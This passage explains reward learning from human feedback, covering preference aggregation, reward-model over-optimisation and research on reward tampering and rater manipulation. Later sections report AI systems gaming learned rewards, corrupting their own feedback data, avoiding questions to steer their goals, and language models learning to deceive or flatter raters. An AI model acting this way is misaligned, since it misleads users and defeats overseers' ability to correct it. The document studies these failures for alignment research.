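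These results support work on better models of people, but the tests were easy because the machine had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The proof also assumes that behaviour determines one best reward function once the model of the person is right. It therefore applies only after somebody has made the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for.

Irrational behaviour can be informative to a machine that models it correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that wrongly assuming a person is nearly rational hurt reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she doesn't notice a larger one further away. A machine that assumes she considered both will infer that the distant reward can't be much better.

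### How reliable is each kind of answer?

The dish-clearing example used assumed values of β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β from data instead. Separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops, they gave a person a known reward function to pursue, collected her responses, and chose the β that made those responses most probable.

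When simulated people made many random mistakes, the fitted β worked much better than a default of 1 and nearly as well as the true β. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If the owner wants care but picks the clip of the stacked dishes by mistake, a robot that starts with even odds and assumes a β of 0.5 will lower its probability that she wants care to 38%. With a β of 5, the probability falls to 0.7%. If she never makes mistakes, a low β does less harm, because the robot is less certain of her true reward function but still ranks it among the best explanations of her answers.

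A fitted β also helped when simulated people were short-sighted or paid too much attention to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic about what would happen. The optimists made systematic mistakes, and a β that fitted their behaviour under one reward function often didn't fit it under another. A machine with an exact model of the bias often did much better than one with only a fitted β.

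These results also weaken the advice to start with demonstrations and then ask for comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order is not always best, even when a person is equally reliable at both. If she makes many mistakes, a comparison can be more informative because it limits her to two carefully chosen options. A demonstration lets her choose among a huge number of actions, and many of those she might pick by accident provide little information about what she wants.

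They tested this with seven people in a grid world whose controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, and helped most when the machine could choose which kind of feedback to request. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is. Fitting β also requires giving a person a known reward function to pursue, so that her mistakes can be counted. That is easy with coloured squares in a grid, but nobody can give her one for being a good friend.

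### When words and actions conflict

Using a separate β for each kind of data still assumes that all the data reflects the same goal. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A method will confidently infer that she wants toast if it learns from what she says, or cake if it learns from what she does.

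Multiplying the probabilities works badly here, because every reward function makes one of the two sources very unlikely. What remains after rescaling depends on tiny numbers that may reflect little except errors in the models of Alice. Adding the two reward functions doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She says she wants the shortest one, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The table gives each flight a penalty, where lower is better:

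| Flight | Hours count nine times as much as dollars | Dollars count nine times as much as hours | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | **18** | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | **35** |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **18** | 82 | 50 |

The average selects the five-hour flight, which neither source favours, and hides their disagreement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the assistant to consider reward functions that would select any of the four flights, and to ask Alice before booking.

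Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), looks for compromises in behaviour instead of averaging the reward functions:

1. Draw a random share, for example 30%.
2. Simulate runs in which an agent pursues cake 30% of the time and toast 70% of the time.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains the whole mixture.
4. Repeat with other shares, which gives a range of possible reward functions.

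An agent that plans with any reward function in this range does at least as well on Alice's true reward as it would with the worse of the two original functions. Where both sources favour the same behaviour, such as washing dishes with soap, every reward function in the range favours it too.

The agent can then avoid steps that would rule out something Alice might want. In a simulated kitchen, it can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or toast. It should make the dough and stop, because both possible goals need dough and the next step would commit it to one of them. Of the seven methods Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried, MIRD and a more cautious variant were the least likely to let one goal override the other. But with each of these two methods, the agent sometimes did nothing instead of making the dough.

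The variant allows for each source being right about some features and wrong about others. Suppose both sources also show a slight liking for pasta, which requires unused flour. If Alice's words are wrong about toast and her habits are wrong about cake, pasta is the best meal, so the agent should leave the flour alone. MIRD makes the dough anyway. The variant preserves the flour, but allowing for more error means it has to leave more undone, and it is no longer guaranteed to follow the sources wherever they agree.

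These experiments used one tiny environment with a few features, and the researchers expect the method to require a lot of resources in realistic settings. They also did not test having the agent ask for clarification. Asking will show what Alice wants if she misspoke or the assistant misunderstood her, but if she says "toast" to impress people, she may well say it again.

### A pleased majority and a harmed minority

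Most reward predictors for language models learn from many people at once, and they receive the text but not the identity of the person who judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the predictor's input hidden context. They imagine a chatbot that advises students about college and learns from its users' comparisons. Most users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the two groups value the possible answers as follows:

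| Group | Share of users | Answer about the grant | Answer with other advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income students | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low-income students | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average over all users | | 2.0 | 0.8 |

If everyone picks the answer that is better for them, the other advice wins 80% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a gap of log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39 points, in favour of the other advice. The chatbot then learns to leave out the grant, although mentioning it has the higher average value. The data would be the same even if the grant were worth 1,000 to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average value from such comparisons, however many there are.

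With only two answers, the predictor sides with the majority. With more, it follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they win against all the others on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for a predictor that can give any score to any answer, has unlimited data and sees every pair equally often. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

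| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the predictor gives B the highest score. Without C in the comparisons, A would have won, so the result depends partly on which answers are in the data. The 60% could also make A win by pretending to like B least, which would lower B's average to 40%. People who understand the rule thus have a reason to misreport their preferences.

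The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this failure to choose A as a known defect of the Borda count that reward predictors inherit. It also reports Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a vast number of answers, and the model itself changes as people judge them. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, though the grant example needs only two answers and a simple majority.

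Pooling people's comparisons does no harm when their differences amount to similar random noise on every answer, because the predictor then ranks answers by their average value. The Borda count's tendency to play down extreme values can also be useful, since a system that always served the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If people gave scores instead of comparisons, the predictor could learn the average, but people could gain influence by exaggerating.

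### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the predictor gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, it estimates a mean μ and a spread σ for every answer, and the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. Another version assigns a probability to each of several fixed scores. A wide range suggests that people judge the answer by different standards.

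They tested both versions on the Anthropic comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, without telling the predictor which question the crowdworkers had answered. In the version with a mean and a spread, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when all the data were about helpfulness, and 77% when they were all about harmlessness. With both sets together, it accounted for only 53%, which showed that the predictor was missing information.

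The researchers also showed the predictors pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Instead of the average score, they could use a cautious score near the bottom of an answer's range, which penalises answers that some of the data rate badly:

| Predictor | Prefers the harmful answer | Correctly picks the more helpful answer to ordinary requests |
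|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed scores, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Compared with the standard predictor, the cautious score roughly halved the share of harmful choices but was two percentage points less accurate on ordinary requests. The improvement came entirely from the caution, since the average score did worse than the standard predictor.

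This approach suits harmful requests because an answer that some people find dangerous is often worth avoiding. But it could make the grant example worse. Scores for answers about the grant would vary widely, because a few users value them highly and most do not, so a cautious chatbot might avoid them even more. Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend that developers examine such answers themselves, which seems better here because developers who noticed the disagreement could find out who the minority are and what they stand to lose.

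### Whose views do current predictors reflect?

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared the scores of existing predictors with the social, economic and political opinions of different demographic groups. How closely they matched depended mostly on the predictor and less on the group, but the predictors consistently matched some groups better than others. A developer who picks a predictor for its accuracy is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, whose opinions will earn more reward.

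*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows that predictors take on values from the language models they are built on, as well as from the people who supply the comparisons. The researchers had predictors score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then used tools from the psychology of language to analyse the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Predictors built on Meta's Llama models differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma models.

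The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the underlying models give to words. It persisted when they trained their own predictors and controlled for the source and quantity of the comparisons. This is good evidence that the comparisons did not cause the differences. One-token replies are an unusual test and don't show how much the differences matter in full answers. But recruiting a more representative group of labellers can't be a complete solution if part of a predictor's values comes from text that no labeller has judged.

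### Are preferences the right target?

Tan and colleagues object to treating preferences as the basic material of human values, and to representing them with one number. They argue that a predictor would have the wrong target even if it predicted each person's preferences exactly and developers had found a fair way to combine them.

The paper gives the example of a person who has to choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one country would settle the choice, but it probably wouldn't. A reward predictor, however, has to rank one option above the other or give them the same score.

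A preference also doesn't show the reasons behind it, as Sotala had argued. Tan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards such as honesty and helpfulness, weighs those standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A machine that learned these standards could better predict what she would endorse in a new situation. They suggest that language models could provide an approximate understanding of words like "honest" within a more structured model of how people think.

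Some values also depend on what happened earlier, such as a promise, and a reward based only on the present situation can miss them. Daniel Kasenberg, Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz, who favour giving machines explicit norms, raised this difficulty in 2018, and Tan and colleagues repeat it. People can write norms in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". For example, a rule might forbid a robot from lending a borrowed tool to anyone else until the robot has returned it. People can read such a rule and object to it.

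Preferences also change, partly because of the systems meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through interaction, and that a record of what they want today may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. If we judge a system only by whether its users are satisfied, we can't tell whether it respects them or has changed what they want.

Tan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. A college adviser that met such a standard would tell students about financial aid even if most of them found it boring.

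There is still a good case for learning from preferences. Tan and colleagues accept that reward functions are useful because they are compact, while a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and of little help in new situations. More expressive alternatives are also harder to learn. If a utility function can depend on a person's whole history, then someone who buys ten apples and two oranges may like apples better, or may value only that exact sequence of purchases. Tan and colleagues consider rewards suitable for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

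Explicit norms don't remove the need for human judgement either. People disagree about norms as well as preferences, and two accepted norms can conflict in a particular case. Someone also has to decide whether an answer meets the standard of a good adviser. With millions of answers to judge, developers will probably train a model on a sample of human judgements, and that model is again a reward predictor.

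The more practical lesson from this criticism is that it matters what question developers ask people. Tan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. The chatbot's users said which answer they preferred for themselves. If developers had asked which answer a good adviser would give to a student whose finances are unknown, many high-income students might have chosen the one about the grant. The predictor could learn from those comparisons with the same formula, but the developers would have to justify the standard they asked people to apply.

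## What happens when the agent exploits the predictor or its data?

Even when developers ask people a well-chosen question, the agent still trains on a predictor's estimates and can raise its reward in two unwanted ways. The dish-clearing robot may discover that the predictor gives a high score to dishes hidden under a tablecloth, because no comparison included a tablecloth. This is over-optimisation, in which the predicted reward keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse. Or the robot may hide a broken glass behind the bin, so that its owner gives a good rating to a kitchen she hasn't fully seen. This is data corruption, because the rating no longer reflects what she wants. Further comparisons can correct the predictor's mistake about the tablecloth, but they can't correct its mistake about the glass if the robot controls what she sees.

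### Measuring over-optimisation

To find the point where behaviour starts to get worse, researchers need a second measure of quality that the agent doesn't train on. People could provide it, but they would have to make a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large predictor instead. This "gold" predictor had six billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. Smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of these labels.

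Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model against one of the small predictors and tracked the gold score. They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the small predictor picks one. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small predictor's score kept rising.

They measured how far the model had moved by the KL divergence, which is the average of the logarithm in the drift penalty for language models. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

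best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the score rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero when d is 5. If b were 0.1, the peak would be twice as high and occur at twice the value of d. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000.

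Optimising against larger predictors produced higher peak gold scores, and b shrank smoothly as the predictors grew. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This last result rests on only two sizes of language model.

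Surprisingly, the drift penalty raised the small predictor's score at a given distance from the starting model but not the gold score, so it worked much like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the model much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

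The gold score can fall only if the relation between predicted and true reward changes as the answers become unusual. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the predictor may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen this problem in other experiments with InstructGPT. Random errors alone would not make the score fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with a high predicted reward then selects for noise as much as for quality, so each extra predicted point brings, on average, only half a true point, but the true reward still rises.

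Collecting fresh labels during training should delay the fall in score. If developers split a total distance d into k rounds and retrain the predictor on fresh labels before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning gives a final score higher by b·d·log k. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The prediction agrees with the 2017 Pong result, in which endless rallies appeared when all the labels came from the start of training.

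The gold predictor makes the measurements possible, but it also defines which answers count as good. The experiments therefore leave out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want, such as the one that led Ziegler's labellers to reward copying.

### How far does more data help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a share p of these answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

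σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is about 8.7, so letting the model drift beyond a K of 8.7 cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

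The researchers tested the formula with a gold predictor of 70 billion parameters and smaller trained predictors of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each trained predictor chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any number of answers. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, this peak score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which increases by only about 40% over this range.

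For the smallest predictor with error-free labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line explained 57.1%. But the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than this curve when a third of the labels were wrong. The experiment therefore shows that returns diminish steeply, but it is weaker evidence for the exact curve.

It is even weaker evidence for the theory behind the curve, because the theory assumes that comparisons give no information about answers that were not compared, while the real predictors had to score answers to prompts that were not in their training data. Aouad and colleagues also used a gold predictor instead of people, and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model. They list human preferences and policy training as future work.

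### A reward that cannot train a second agent

A predictor can seem accurate because the agent trained alongside it never reaches the situations that the predictor misjudges. Ibarz and colleagues noticed this earlier with frozen predictors in Atari. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied the causes in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They compared the original agent, which trained alongside the predictor, with new agents that trained on the frozen version.

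In the half-cheetah running task, McKinney and colleagues kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of 1 to 8 million steps. With more training, the first agent earned more true reward, but new agents trained with the resulting predictor earned less. Judging the predictors only by the first agent would therefore have made those from longer runs look better. The comparisons from a run with 8 million steps came mostly from good running, while those from a run with 1 million steps covered the whole range from bad to good. The researchers suspect that the predictor in the longer runs learned to distinguish good running from very good running, and gave poor guidance to a beginner that could hardly move.

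Their other test used a grid with two rooms and a small doorway, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The first agent rarely visited the outer room, so the comparisons gave the predictor little information about it, and the predictor sometimes assigned high rewards to random squares there. Some new agents went to those squares and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five predictors, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. The predictors made different mistakes in the outer room, so averaging them reduced the falsely high rewards.

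These are simple tasks with simulated comparisons, and the effect of longer training did not appear in the grids. The test is still useful, because a predictor that can train only the agent it was trained alongside may not have learned what people want.

Averaging is one of two common remedies for over-optimisation. The other is pessimism, which lowers the predicted reward wherever the predictor is uncertain. According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the most likely reward function can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover the right situations. Both remedies work only where the predictors disagree or are uncertain, so neither corrects a mistake that all of them learned from the same labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, states in its full title that ensembles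 of predictors "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The rise and fall of the true score is the best supported of the 2022 findings. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Rafael Rafailov and others that found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, so removing the predictor does not avoid the problem. Gao and colleagues warned, however, that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a predictor, which they thought their own models were too weak to do. The 2026 experiment doesn't settle this, because its answers came from a four-billion-parameter model that was never trained against the predictor.

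### Comparisons and stories in one model

In the experiments above, the labels always reflected the gold score, apart from some random noise. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, ask what happens if the agent can interfere with the labels. In their model, a person supplies data at every step, the predictor learns from the data, and the updated predictor turns the agent's observation into a reward. The data can take any form, so Christiano's comparisons and Riedl and Harrison's stories can both be inputs to this kind of predictor, and an agent might corrupt either.

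In one scenario, an AI system runs a city and learns what residents want through a website. The system discovers that it can submit as many opinions as it likes. It approves everything it does, including its own approvals, and the residents' opinions soon have no influence.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two reasons why an agent might corrupt its data. The incentive is direct if the agent does so to raise its future rewards, and indirect if it prefers the corrupting behaviour for some other reason. For example, a robot might disconnect a microphone to keep a shelf tidy, and so stop hearing its owner's complaints. An indirect incentive is mainly dangerous if the corrupted data then encourage the same behaviour. Otherwise, the robot will eventually do something else and hear the complaints again.

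Everitt and Hutter later marked the report as superseded by *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019). The newer paper analyses when tampering with a reward function or its inputs helps an agent pursue its goal, and gives design principles that remove this incentive. The older report is still useful here because it discusses comparisons and stories together.

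### The robot in the shower

The report builds on *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which describes a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Suppose the house has three rooms, and the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall and the shower. The robot knows that its sensor is faulty in at most one room, but not which one.

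| Where the robot is | Report about that room only | Reports about kitchen, hall and shower |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

With the reports in the middle column, the shower looks as good as the kitchen. From what the robot has seen, the fault could be in any of the three rooms, or there could be none. Staying in the shower for another hour only produces more 1s. In the last column, two rooms report that the shower is worth 0 and one reports 1. Since at most one room is faulty, the two must be right, and the fault is in the room that reports 1.

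Everitt and colleagues call the second kind of data decoupled because it gives the agent information about situations other than the one it is in. In their theorems, they measure an agent's performance by regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the truth from the start. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If any true reward and any fault are possible, no agent can guarantee regret below half the worst possible regret. The proof resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about opposite values. For every combination of rewards and faults, another combination reverses both and produces identical reports, so an agent that does well under one does badly under the other.

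Restricting the faults is not enough if the robot only receives reports about its current situation. Everitt and colleagues assume that some situations are known to be safe and that at most q of the others are faulty, where q is at least 2. They also make the task easier by letting the robot go anywhere, stay where it likes, and choose from many good situations. Even so, they construct cases in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of situations not known to be safe. With 100 such situations, the average loss approaches 0.99 per step, out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the reports only as evidence, and doesn't seek high readings for their own sake, does as badly for nearly any starting beliefs, because it has no way to find out which readings are false.

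Decoupled data remove this obstacle if the robot can reach every situation and can learn the reward of each one either from a safe situation or from more than 2q situations. More than 2q reports guarantee a correct majority, as in the three-room house, where q is 1 and each room has three reports. The robot can then learn the true rewards in a finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero. The proof's upper limit on that time is enormous, about 21 billion steps for a house with ten rooms, four actions and at most five expected steps between any two rooms. A sensible robot would be much faster than the random walk in the proof, but we can't tell from the theorem how much faster.

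When better data are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less. Their quantilising agent visits every situation, lists those whose reported reward is above a threshold, and picks one at random. If at most one situation in 1,000 is faulty, a threshold of about 0.97 keeps average regret below about 0.06. This guarantee again requires an easy world where the agent can stay wherever it chooses. They also define a version for more realistic worlds but consider it unsuitable for practical use.

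### Which situations does each kind of data describe?

Kinds of human data differ in how far they reach beyond the moment in which the agent receives them:

| Kind of data | Situations it informs about | Could it expose the faulty shower? |
|---|---|---|
| Score given on the spot | Only the current one | No |
| Human action | Those the person could reach within a few steps | Sometimes, if people act near the shower and the robot sees them correctly |
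| Comparison of past clips | Past events in the clips | Yes, if a person later judges a clip of the shower somewhere the sensor works |
| Story | Any situation a storyteller describes | Yes, if stories cover it and reach the robot in enough places |
| Careful evaluation in the laboratory | Any situation the evaluator considers | Yes, if the laboratory is known to be safe |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that scores and human actions are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves, but that stories and laboratory evaluations could under fairly realistic assumptions. They expect agents that draw on several sources to be safest. For instance, a robot that misreads its owner's movements in one room can go wrong if her movements in the other rooms give it no information about what she wants.

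The case for stories is weaker in practice than in the theorem. A story can describe anything, but hardly anyone tells stories about whether a robot should stand in a shower unless researchers ask for them. Everitt and colleagues also point out that an agent that learns from stories could find a place where it receives only stories about its own greatness. Quixote could not do this because its set of stories was complete before training began.

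All of this assumes that whether a report is faulty depends on where the agent is, not on what the report is about. This is reasonable for a wet sensor but not for a mistaken belief. If everybody in the house wrongly thinks a cleaning product is harmless, the reports from all the rooms will agree and be wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors in people's judgement need different assumptions.

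The theorem gives a simple measure of richness, which compares the number of situations from which the agent can learn about each reward with twice the number of possible faults. Nobody can make this comparison for honesty or kindness, because there is no natural list of situations and nobody knows how many reports are faulty. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich decoupled data must be to remove the indirect incentive, and how to measure that richness. They also ask how to guarantee that a particular predictor learns correctly, since it could draw the wrong conclusions even from good data.

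### Planning with data that have not arrived

Rich data can teach a predictor that tampering is bad, but a patient agent might accept a low reward at first and keep feeding the predictor false data until it stops rating tampering as bad. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider how an agent should treat future data when evaluating a plan.

Suppose the city's AI system compares two plans: mending the roads, which the predictor scores at 5, and flooding the website with its own approval, which the predictor scores at 1. If the system flooded the website, the retrained predictor would score the second plan at 10.

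- A stationary reward function uses only the data received so far. The system compares 5 with 1 and mends the roads.
- A dynamic reward function adds the data that each plan would produce. The system compares 5 with 10 and floods the website.
- A counterfactual reward function uses the data that would have arrived if the system had followed some default policy, such as leaving the website alone. Flooding the site no longer changes any score, so the system mends the roads.

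The stationary version has no direct incentive to corrupt data, but its goal changes each time data arrive, so it may keep abandoning its plans. It has no reason to learn more about what people want. It might steal even if it knows that people will object, because the objection isn't yet in the predictor's data. If it understands that new data will change its goal, it has a reason to stop the data from arriving, possibly by disabling the people who provide them. Everitt and Hutter would therefore use this version only in agents that don't take changes to their goal into account.

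The dynamic version makes consistent plans and can anticipate objections, but it may have an incentive to corrupt its data. Everitt and Hutter offer two remedies. The first is to merge the agent and the predictor into one perfect Bayesian reasoner, which cannot plan to shift its own beliefs in a chosen direction because it learns nothing from evidence it already expects. This usually requires too much computation. The second is to forbid any plan after which the predictor's expected belief differs from its present one, though sometimes no plan meets this condition.

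The counterfactual version is consistent and has no direct incentive to corrupt data. However, it must simulate what would have happened under the default policy, and it can ask people about something it needs to know only if that policy would have asked. The choice of default policy therefore matters a great deal.

Everitt and Hutter note that agents that learn without an explicit model of the world, as most agents in practical use do, come closest to the dynamic version. How much this matters depends on how the agent is trained. A chatbot rewarded for a single answer gains nothing from corrupting next month's data, but it does gain from influencing the person who rates that answer.

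### Choosing which parent to ask

An agent can also steer its learning without falsifying anything. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. A successful banker gets a reward of 10 and a successful doctor gets 1. If the child knows that her mother will answer "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

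A learning process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change the reward function it learns on average. This still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent should try to win a chess game for white or for black, and the agent plays the side the coin names. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The safest processes are uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world and the agent's actions can only reveal it.

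Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with a mother, a father, some money and a stethoscope. Each step cost 0.1, and an agent that asked nobody gave each career a weight of one half. They compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose correct goal was whatever the mother would say if asked:

| What the agents know | Standard agent's behaviour | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent |
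|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but the answer is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows the answer but asks anyway, because its goal changes only if it asks. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would reduce its reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to this kind of waste. After a suitable relabelling of the rewards, the agent will choose a plan that is certainly worse by the standard of every goal it might learn.

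The counterfactual agent did better partly because the researchers had defined the mother's answer as correct. This hardly matters in the second row, where both parents agree and the standard agent still ignores them. For complex values, somebody would have to specify whose answer counts and what qualifies as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. This conflicts with the best remedy for over-optimisation, which is to keep collecting comparisons during training, because continued correction gives the agent something to influence. Developers who fix the learning process in advance lose the chance to correct the predictor.

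### Do trained models influence their raters?

Ordinary training can produce similar behaviour even in a model that doesn't plan ahead, as the agents in these theories do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that brought better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so a developer who read a few dozen ordinary conversations would probably have missed the problem.

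The users were simulated, and the researchers made some of them easy to exploit, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward manipulation. It does show that training will find exploitable users if they exist. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. These measures helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The filter is outside the conversation, so its ratings are less exposed to manipulation than the user's. But it is also a model with blind spots, and training against it can lead to over-optimisation again.

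In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave real people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and a method for detecting deliberately planted deception did not reliably detect this kind.

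A similar problem affected the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The update changed several things at once, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the simulated results are relevant to real users.

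Collecting feedback later seems to help. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues showed evaluators a simulation of what happened after a model's advice before asking them to rate it. The rating then depends less on how convincing the advice sounded, which is the purpose of decoupled data. Models trained on these ratings gave better advice about shopping, restaurants and courses than models trained on immediate ratings. The method suits advice whose results soon become visible, such as which dishwasher to buy. A student who follows advice about a career may need twenty years to judge it, and by then the advice may have changed what she wants.
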